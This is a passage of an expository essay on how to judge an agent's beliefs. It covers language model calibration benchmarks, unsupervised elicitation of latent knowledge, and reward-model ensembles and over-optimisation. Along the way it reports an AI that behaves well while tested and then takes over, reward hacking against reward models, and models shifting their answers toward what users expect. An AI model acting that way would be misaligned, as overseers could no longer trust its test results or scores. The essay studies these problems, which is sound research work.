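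Averaging is harder when a choice has permanent consequences. If the lever agent's second lever were a trap, its caution would be saving it 0.2 a round, and its record would look the same. To tell good judgment from luck, a judge has to consider how the agent would do in other possible worlds. The verdict then depends on the judge's own prior, because trying the second lever is the better choice if the trap's probability is below 0.8 and the worse one if it is above.

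One attempt to settle this is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known measure of machine intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that the score depends almost entirely on the weights. For any particular AIXI agent, some universal prior gives it a score close to 0 while another policy scores close to 1. Under another choice of weights, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum possible.

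A judge could demand less, and reject a policy only if it is dominated, meaning that some rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is dominated when all computable environments count. For any rival, some environment rewards the original policy and punishes the rival at the point where they first differ. A reader commenting on the online dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* cites a related result in statistics, Abraham Wald's complete class theorems, under which the undominated procedures are, apart from some technical exceptions, the Bayesian ones for all possible priors. Avoiding domination therefore does little to distinguish one prior from another.

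The dialogue raises a different worry about judging by results. One participant argues that people should judge approaches to reasoning by what they produce, since machine learning has advanced by trying many algorithms and keeping the ones that work. The other replies that this isn't enough if one of the candidates is an algorithm that will "play nice while you're being tested" and then take over the world. That algorithm would have an excellent record for reasons unrelated to its merit. This participant thinks people also need a theory that helps them avoid such algorithms, or a way to inspect an algorithm's inner workings.

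### Useful falsehoods

A forager who thinks 1 percent of toadstools are poisonous does as well as one who knows the figure is 5 percent. A false belief can even lead to better results than a true one. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) deliberately give an agent a prior that allows for terrible losses that never happen.

The actual rewards in their model are between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, much to lose. Suppose L is 100 and the agent assigns a 2 percent chance to a new plan leading to a permanent reward of −100. Even if the plan otherwise earns the maximum of 1, its expected value is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02. If the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, it hands control to a trusted mentor,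 which can be a person or another AI.

This resembles the dogmatic prior, but the mentors keep the agent from getting stuck. They also take over at random times, with a probability of 10 percent on round 1,000 and 1 percent on round 1,000,000. If a mentor pulled the second lever during one of these periods, the lever agent would learn that this lever yields 1. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time. They also prove that the agent, when acting on its own, never causes a kind of event that a sufficiently short program could recognise unless a mentor has caused that kind of event first.

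Ramsey could accept such a prior, since he thought a habit could be good because it produced useful degrees of belief. But its usefulness depends on the purpose, and anyone who used it to price insurance against a reward of −100 would pay for protection against something that can't happen. The designers can call these losses imaginary only because they know the real range of rewards, which the agent doesn't. Someone who wants an accurate description of the world therefore can't rely on success in action alone.

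### The three standards compared

The table uses the dependent model from earlier as the rival forecaster for the coin. For the lever, it assumes the judge knows what the second lever yields. Without that knowledge, the judge would see only an agent that expects 0.2 a round and gets it.

| | Match with frequencies | Success at prediction | Success in action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating coin | Good over all tosses, bad on tosses that follow a 1 | Bad: 91 bits worse than the rival after 100 tosses | Bad against the informed opponent (a loss of about $51), harmless for the shopkeeper who needs only the total |
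| Lever | Faultless | Faultless: no rival can have a lower log loss | Bad: 0.8 a round below what the agent could earn |
| Borrowed from outside the agent | Observed outcomes and a choice of which cases to group together | Observed outcomes, a rival and a scoring rule | A utility function, a set of decisions, and knowledge of what other actions would have brought |
| Not covered | What errors cost, and outcomes that nobody observes | What errors cost, and disagreements that no observation settles | Errors that affect no decision in the set, and results of untried actions that nobody knows |

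## Can a language model tell that its own answers are wrong?

The theorems so far concern agents that are coherent by definition. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, is a neural network trained to predict text and then to give useful answers. It has no stated prior, doesn't update by Bayes' rule, and can give probabilities that contradict each other. Dawid's theorem and related theorems therefore apply to it only by analogy.

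*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures these contradictions without using the right answers. The researchers ask a model for the probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence with and without that outcome, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines the last number from the others. For example, if a model gives the outcome 50 percent, and the evidence 80 percent with the outcome and 40 percent without it, its posterior should be 67 percent. If it gives 90 percent, its probabilities are inconsistent whether or not the outcome occurs. The researchers also found that models shift their probabilities towards an outcome when the user expects it, even after allowing for the user's opinion as possible evidence. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a simpler check. It reorders or rewords the options, or negates the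 question, and looks at whether the model's decision changes.

Inconsistent answers can reveal a model's errors without an answer key. If a model gives two different answers to the same sum, at least one is wrong. But a mistake that the model makes the same way every time produces no contradiction. Suppose a model gets one question wrong at random in one run out of five, and a misconception makes it give the same wrong answer to another question every time. If somebody runs each question five times and takes the majority answer, the answer to the first will be right at least 94 percent of the time, and the answer to the second will always be wrong.

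### Asking how confident the model is

The simplest self-check is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but with less well calibrated probabilities.

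ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 more recent models on 200 private questions with four options each. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning, while others asked for a particular word in a well-known book or for something the model had no way to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They compared the models by Brier score. Someone who picks at random and always states 25 percent gets ¼ × 0.75² + ¾ × 0.25² = 0.1875, and lower is better.

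The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, where lower is better. This was slightly ahead of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about the same as someone who claims to be certain of every answer and is wrong on 37 percent of them. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25 percent confidence, although they were right more often than that.

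A model's stated confidence is hard to interpret without a record of how often it is right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98 percent, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97 percent of the answers right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84 percent. Fable 5 stated only 89 percent and was right as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Sánchez also had models search a folder of financial documents. On the questions that required the most steps, accuracy ranged from 38 to 71 percent when the folder included irrelevant files, and stated confidence did not reliably indicate which answers were wrong.

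### Guessing when it doesn't know

Instead of asking for a number, a tester can let the model decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, ask difficult factual questions and tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because a wrong answer is worse than none. Their "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

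so it shows how often the model answers wrongly when it fails to give the correct answer. The rates for late 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), differ enormously between leading models.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
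| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The hallucination rate depends on how willing a model is to risk a wrong answer as well as on how well it can tell what it knows, so a high rate doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. The test's main score adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. A perfectly calibrated model with a 60 percent chance of being right on every question should answer them all. It would get 40 percent of them wrong and have a hallucination rate of 100 percent.

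The published figures imply that Claude Opus 5.5 answers about 65 percent of the questions correctly and 17 percent wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58 percent correctly and 5 percent wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the higher score, but Claude Opus 5.5 would be ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.6 points. In the first version of the test, a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36.

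A model can also contain better information about its accuracy than it reports. To produce an answer, a neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a direction in these activations that gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether the model's answer is right. The model's stated confidence depends on a different direction, nearly at a right angle to the first, so one is a poor guide to the other. When the researchers adjusted the activations to make the stated confidence follow the internal estimate, calibration improved considerably. Some of the overconfidence is therefore a failure to report what the network has already computed. But researchers can confirm that the internal estimate is calibrated only by comparing it with answers already known to be right or wrong.

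### Why consistency does not single out truth

Finding such a signal without an answer key would be very useful, especially for questions that people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this. They reasoned that a claim and its negation cannot both be true, and that few other features in a language model share this structure.

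Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It then trains a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a probability. If the probe gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, its penalty for that question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is zero only if the two probabilities add up to one. An agent with credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial breaks this rule. The second term stops the probe from giving both texts 0.5.

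Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any way of sorting the questions into two groups can satisfy this test perfectly. Suppose we sort them by whether they contain an odd number of letters, and the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for the first group and the reverse for the second. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the penalty is zero. There are about 10^30 ways to sort 100 questions into two groups, and all of them can get a penalty of zero this way, so the penalty can't be used to tell them apart.

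The theorem shows that such probes are possible, but not that the method will find them. A probe can only use features that the activations contain, and truth might be the most prominent one, so Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. On ordinary film reviews, contrast-consistent search and two standard clustering methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than chance. The clustering methods now separated the texts by the added word, as did many of the probes from contrast-consistent search, some perfectly.

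In a more realistic version, the text included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, Alice disliked capitalism, and the examples showed her always giving the wrong answer when a text was about a company. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's answer on new texts about companies, but still did well on other topics.

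Farquhar and colleagues expect more demanding consistency tests to have a similar problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent, so a consistency test might find one of them instead of the model's own beliefs. The experiments don't fully establish this explanation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the first Alice experiment might only have been detecting whether two words in the text matched.

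### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to overcome the problem with a stronger requirement, that a model should be able to predict each of its answers from all the others. Their method is called internal coherence maximisation. It starts with unlabelled examples, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score:

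score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, the method hides each example's label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. This sum is a log score with its sign reversed, except that the model is predicting its own labels instead of events in the world. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

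The search works as follows.

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example, show the model the ones labelled so far, and give the new one the label that the model considers more probable.
3. If this creates a contradiction, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true, try the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keep the one with the best score.
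4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T gradually falls. With the published settings, a change that costs 5 points has a 61 percent chance of surviving at the start and about 2 percent after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search get out of a poor starting point.
5. Go back to step 2, sometimes revisiting old labels, and finally train the model on the labels it has produced.

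The contradiction rule is needed because each label is trivially easy to predict from the rest if every label is "true". When the researchers removed the rule on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot responses, the search almost always gave every example the same label.

The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected they had accidentally trained on the right answers. They repeated the experiment with the answers deleted from the file, and one of them replicated it with separate code. The table gives accuracy on new examples for Llama 3.1 models.

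| Task | Model's own labels | Labels from people or an answer key | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

On the blog posts, human judges were right only about 60 percent of the time, so the method brought out an ability that most people lack. The method's accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

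These successes are hard to explain unless the models already had a usable idea of mathematical correctness or truth. In support of this, Wen and colleagues found that a model learned much less from labels that were as accurate as its own but had their mistakes in random places. They suspect that the model's own labels work better because they fit its understanding of the task, including where that understanding is wrong.

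Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method was bound to fail. They imagined a person who prefers poems about the sun and built pairs of poems in which only the better one mentions the word "sun". The only instruction was to judge which poem is better. The method did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The method's labels can agree with each other under some other idea of quality, and its score doesn't measure whether they match what this person wants. Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to check whether a model interprets an instruction as intended.

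### The most salient feature wins

With the poems, the model had no way to know what the person wanted. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the prompt clearly asks for one thing but another feature of the data is more salient to the model. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They replaced internal coherence maximisation with a related method that uses less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples after seeing its own previous labels. They also tested contrast-consistent search, other probes, and probes they had trained with correct labels on the much easier task of judging which of two numbers is larger.

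One dataset contained pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with a randomly chosen answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and question marks usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient of these features.

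Another dataset contained statements by politicians and other public figures, each labelled for whether it was factually correct and which political side it favoured. When the prompt was about politics, every method's answers matched political leaning. When the prompt was about correctness, the answers still matched political leaning better than correctness, except for one group of methods that combined many probes. On comments from a news site, nearly every method's answers matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about explicitness.

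These answers are worse than random errors because they form a sensible pattern. Labels that sort statements by political side are consistent, and each is easy to predict from the others. Someone who checked only for contradictions would conclude that the model was doing well.

Canavan and colleagues also tested detection of malicious computer commands when almost all the training examples were harmless, as they would be in practice. They measured how often a method ranks a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a harmless one, which is 50 percent for a method that guesses. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were harmless, no method got above 75 percent except the one trained on comparing numbers, which reached 87 percent with the larger model and 67 percent with the smaller one. That method had some correct labels to learn from, though for a completely different task.

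The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the right and wrong solutions and middling scores to the opinions, since opinions are neither true nor false. Every method that lacked correct labels for the task gave the opinions scores about as extreme as those it gave the solutions.

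Some of the study's datasets are artificial, none of its methods involved retraining the model, and the researchers didn't consider models that deliberately interfere with the test. But its most worrying point, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that people most need these methods when they have no answer key, and without one they could not have noticed any of the failures above.

### Letting the model grade its own work

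A third approach is to have the model produce an answer and then judge it. Kadavath and colleagues asked models to estimate the probability that an answer they had just proposed was true, with encouraging results on a variety of tasks. The estimates improved when the models first looked at several of their own alternative answers. This approach can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and a second look can catch a careless mistake. But the model judges the answer with the same knowledge it used to produce it, so a misconception that leads it to a wrong answer will also lead it to approve that answer.

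A model that prefers its own work to somebody else's isn't necessarily mistaken, since its work may be better. But a coherent agent expects its own forecasts to beat a rival's whether or not they do. To call the model's preference a bias, somebody needs a measure of quality separate from the model's own judgment.

To mark the answers in their factual test, Jackson and colleagues compared several models with human graders and picked the one that agreed with the graders most often. The model is also given the correct answer to each question, so it doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge.

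A model's assessment of its own answers matters more when its training depends on that assessment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. Wen and colleagues mention two research groups, led by Xuandong Zhao and Shivam Agarwal, that in 2025 trained models without correct answers by making them more certain of what they already tended to say. Wen and colleagues note that this work concentrated on mathematics and coding and on particular Qwen models.

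Suppose a model's most common answer to each of 100 questions is one it gives 70 percent of the time. That answer is right on 80 questions. On the other 20, the right answer is the one it gives the remaining 30 percent of the time. Training for certainty makes the model give its most common answer every time, so it always gets the 80 questions right but never the other 20.

| | Before training | After training |
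|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a single answer | 62% | 80% |
| Probability the model gives its favourite | 70% | 100% |
| How often the favourite is right | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a right answer on the 20 hard questions | 30% | 0% |

Accuracy rises by 18 points although the model has received no new information. Before training, the model was underconfident about its favourite answers. It is now certain of all of them, including the 20 that are wrong. It has also stopped giving the right answers to those 20 questions, so asking them again and comparing the answers would no longer reveal a problem. If its favourites had been right on only 30 questions, the same training would have lowered its accuracy from 42 to 30 percent and raised its reward just as much.

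A model can also learn to be more coherent. Atwell and colleagues trained models to prefer the answers closest to what Bayes' rule implies from the models' own stated probabilities. This made the models more consistent and less inclined to adopt the user's opinion. That is an improvement, but a model that started with absurd probabilities could be just as coherent if it updated them correctly. To correct the starting probabilities, the researchers use data on what is true.

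### The gauge that always agrees with itself

In a well-known example from 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a self-check that cannot fail. A driver, Roxanne, trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full. She also notices that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that it was right this time. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is very accurate, though she has never looked in the tank.

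Vogel used the story against reliabilism, the theory that Beddor extends to priors. If the gauge happens to be reliable, each of Roxanne's beliefs comes from a reliable process, so the theory seems to imply that she knows the gauge is accurate, which seems far too easy. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable. Somebody could test their colour vision the same way, by looking at slides and noting that each one is the colour it appears to be.

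The gauge was certain to agree with itself whether it was accurate or broken, so by Bayes' rule, even a thousand such readings should not make Roxanne any more confident in it.

Language models are in a somewhat better position than Roxanne, because their answers can fail their own checks. Suppose 70 percent of a model's answers are right, and when asked again it repeats 95 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. An answer it repeats then has a 79 percent chance of being right, and one it changes has a 23 percent chance, so the check is worth doing. But the model could not work out the 95 and 60 percent figures by asking itself more questions, because it would need to know which of its answers were right. If it repeated its wrong answers as often as its right ones, the check would be as useless as Roxanne's, and its answers would look just as consistent.

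## What does a reward model's confidence tell us?

People can't grade every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has learned from human judgments, whereas a model that grades its own work can draw only on its own knowledge.

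Its training data are comparisons. Each consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer a person preferred. The reward model gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Only differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the network to minimise its average log score on the labels.

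### A forecast of what labellers choose

The formula's output predicts what labellers like those in the data would choose, and reward models make this prediction fairly well. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several methods and found that their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found that models that judge summaries were well calibrated.

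We have to look outside the reward model to judge whether the chosen answer is good. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries and produced a system that copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers thought hurried labellers had favoured copies because copying was a quick sign of accuracy. A reward model that gave a copied summary a 90 percent chance of winning could have been perfectly calibrated, because its confidence would only have reflected how certain it was of the labellers' choice.

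The size of a score is also easy to misread, because it reflects how many labellers agree, not how much better an answer is. Suppose 95 percent of labellers prefer the tidier of two layouts, but only 60 percent prefer an answer without a dangerous error to one with it, because the rest miss the error. The formula then puts the tidier layout 2.9 points ahead and the safer answer 0.4 points ahead. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that because comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, a reward model can fit them perfectly and still have scores arbitrarily far from the true ones.

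### Training against the score

These errors matter more once a chatbot starts to seek out high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. Smaller models learned from its labels, and the researchers tracked the gold score as they optimised a smaller model's score. One method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gain in gold score closely followed

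gain = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the relative entropy between the optimised chatbot and the original, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the chatbot is worse than when it started. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

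Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall. If the score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality on average, so the chatbot would never get worse as its score rose. Some of the errors must therefore have a different form, such as being larger for the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

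More comparisons help surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the relative entropy that the developers allow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. In both studies a gold model supplied the labels and also defined quality, so neither could detect a mistake by the labeller.

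### Asking several models

One way to find where a reward model is unreliable is to train several and compare their scores. According to *RewardUQ*, such ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. The members usually start from different random settings and sometimes learn from different samples of the data. If the training comparisons determine an answer's score, the members should agree on it. Otherwise, each member extrapolates differently, so the spread of their scores indicates how much the data left undecided.

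This reasoning covers only errors that differ between members. Suppose five models score an answer, and each model's error is the sum of two parts. One part is independent of the other models and has a standard deviation of 1. The other is the same for all five and has a standard deviation of 2. The scores differ from each other by about 1, so someone who looks only at the disagreement will put the error of their average at 1/√5, or about 0.45. But averaging leaves the shared part untouched, and the real figure is

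√(2² + 1²/5) = √4.2 ≈ 2.05

A 95 percent interval based on 0.45 would contain the true quality only about a third of the time, and even less often if more models were added.

| Models | Error that disagreement suggests | Actual error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the loss as an effective number of models,

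J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where J is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Here ρ is 0.8, so the five models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 1.25. In one of their tests, four real reward models were worth about 1.5.

They also prove that the shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. Suppose five models all overrate long answers by two points and underrate short ones by two points. They would give the same scores if long answers were two points better than they are, short ones were two points worse, and the models had no such bias. Any statistic computed from the scores would also be the same. Telling the two cases apart requires further assumptions or a measure of quality that doesn't come from the models.

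### Where shared errors come from

Gleave and Irving saw early signs of this problem. They trained ensembles on labels from a model whose probabilities they knew, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. Asking people to label the comparisons with the most disagreement also worked no better than choosing comparisons at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

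In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of many answers, reward models with a different pretraining seed rated its choices much lower than those with the same seed did. Ensembles with varied pretraining seeds were also harder to exploit.

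Even these ensembles missed some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose from about 8 percent in the original data to about 50 percent. Summaries doubled in length when the researchers trained for quality, and lost their numbers when they trained for factual accuracy. The reward models in the ensembles all scored these changes as improvements. The labellers' choices had not favoured lists, which were about equally common in the answers they preferred and the ones they rejected. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a chatbot towards answers unlike any in the data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

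Pretraining can also give reward models common values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The same developer had trained two of them, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, on the same comparisons. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama model to variants of "Freedom". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training. The members of an ensemble built entirely on Gemma would therefore agree on this question for reasons unrelated to their labels. Mixing the two families would reveal this bias as disagreement, but members that learned from the same labellers would still share the labellers' mistakes.

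### What a larger ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues turned these observations into a theorem. It assumes that a training process produces reward models independently, with scores that stay within fixed limits, and that developers train a chatbot as well as possible on the mean score of n such models. As n grows, the chatbot's true reward approaches what it would have earned from training on r̄, the average score over all the models the process could produce. The expected gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many models.

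If the errors are unbiased, r̄ is the true reward and the chatbot approaches the ideal. Any bias the models share remains in r̄, and the chatbot approaches the result of training on that biased reward just as reliably.

The proof first shows that training on two similar reward functions gives similar results. The difference in true reward is at most a constant times the typical difference between the two functions' scores on the original chatbot's answers. The mean of n independent models typically differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the bound on the difference in true reward shrinks at the same rate. But if scores lie between −1 and 1, the proof shows only that the constant is at most e^(2/λ)/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. For λ = 0.2 this limit is about 110,000, so the theorem guarantees very little for an ensemble of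 five.

The same penalty determines how much damage an error does. The best chatbot for a reward r multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the reward model overrates an answer by N points, that answer gets e^(N/λ) times too much weight compared with an answer the model scores correctly.

For example, suppose the original chatbot is equally likely to give a good answer with a true reward of 1 or a flawed one with a true reward of 0. The reward model correctly gives the good answer a 1 but gives the flawed one a 2.

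| Penalty λ | Excess weight on the flawed answer | Good answers after training on the true reward | Good answers after training on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 times | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 7.4 times | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 55 times | 88% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 22,000 times | 99% | 1% |

The excess weight grows exponentially with the reward error and with 1/λ, which is how Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the damage. The lost reward, however, levels off once the chatbot gives the flawed answer almost every time. If every member of an ensemble overrates the flawed answer by two points, the number of members doesn't change the table.

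### Does caution in training help?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a chatbot close to its starting point, as the table suggests, can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model directly on comparisons labelled by an AI, at three levels of conservatism, with higher levels keeping the model closer to the original. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and checked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of reward hacking, which adds up the periods when the score had improved more than accuracy, rose from 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism to 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest.

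This is weak evidence for a general rule. The experiment covered only three settings and one family of models, and the setting that made the early training more conservative also strengthened the penalty in the later training. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the effect to conservative training making answers less varied, but the three models' outputs were almost equally varied when the later training began. The proof in their appendix also implies that more conservative training should increase variety. Their measure excludes periods when accuracy had improved more than the score, and these made up most of the later training.

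Disagreement within the ensemble rose with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.09, so it gave some warning. But training maximised the average score and did not penalise disagreement.

### What ensembles achieve

An ensemble can lower an answer's score when its members disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of doing this: taking the lowest of five members' scores, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. With best-of-n, both methods practically eliminated over-optimisation for n up to 12,500, and ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 70 percent. In reinforcement learning, the methods also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. These results held when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. However, ensembles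 handle random errors best, and the experiment included no labeller bias that the members could share.

With real human comparisons, the gains were smaller. In Eisenstein and colleagues' test on summaries, those chosen by a single reward model beat the original system's 85.3 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. Ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model reached 87.3 percent, and ensembles with varied pretraining reached 90 percent.

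Afrin and Shihab give a guarantee for this kind of selection. A chatbot produces K answers and returns the one with the highest average score. If the average score's error has variance v, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, then the score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most

√(2v × ln K)

on average, apart from any error that affects all the answers to a prompt equally. The chosen answer is also worse than the best of the K by at most twice this amount on average. The guarantee extends to a search that reacts to earlier scores, provided the errors stay equally well behaved after each reaction, which may not hold when a chatbot keeps training against its evaluators.

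For the five models with a shared error, choosing among 16 answers gives a limit of 4.8 points. Estimating v from disagreement alone would give a limit of 1.1. If the 16 answers were equally good and their errors were independent and normal, the actual overstatement would average about 3.6.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five real reward models on school mathematics problems, where exact answers are available. When choosing among 32 candidate solutions per problem, the full ensemble picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single models on average, and it overstated the quality of its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked significantly better answers than the plain average. They used the exact answers to try to certify a limit on the remaining error, but with 80 pairs of solutions the certified limit was no tighter than the range of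 possible scores. They estimate that a useful limit would have required about 100,000 pairs.

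## Can an agent that learns human values notice that it is learning the wrong ones?

In value learning, an agent starts out uncertain what people want and infers it from their behaviour while it works for them. By contrast, developers who train a chatbot on a reward model fix its goal in advance. The best-known design for value learning is the assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an AI system share a payoff that depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions AssistanceZero, a system that plays such a game in Minecraft, where the person could have any of more than 10^400 goals.

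The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the leading advocate of this approach, hopes that such agents will accept correction because they can learn about their goal from it.

### The off-switch game

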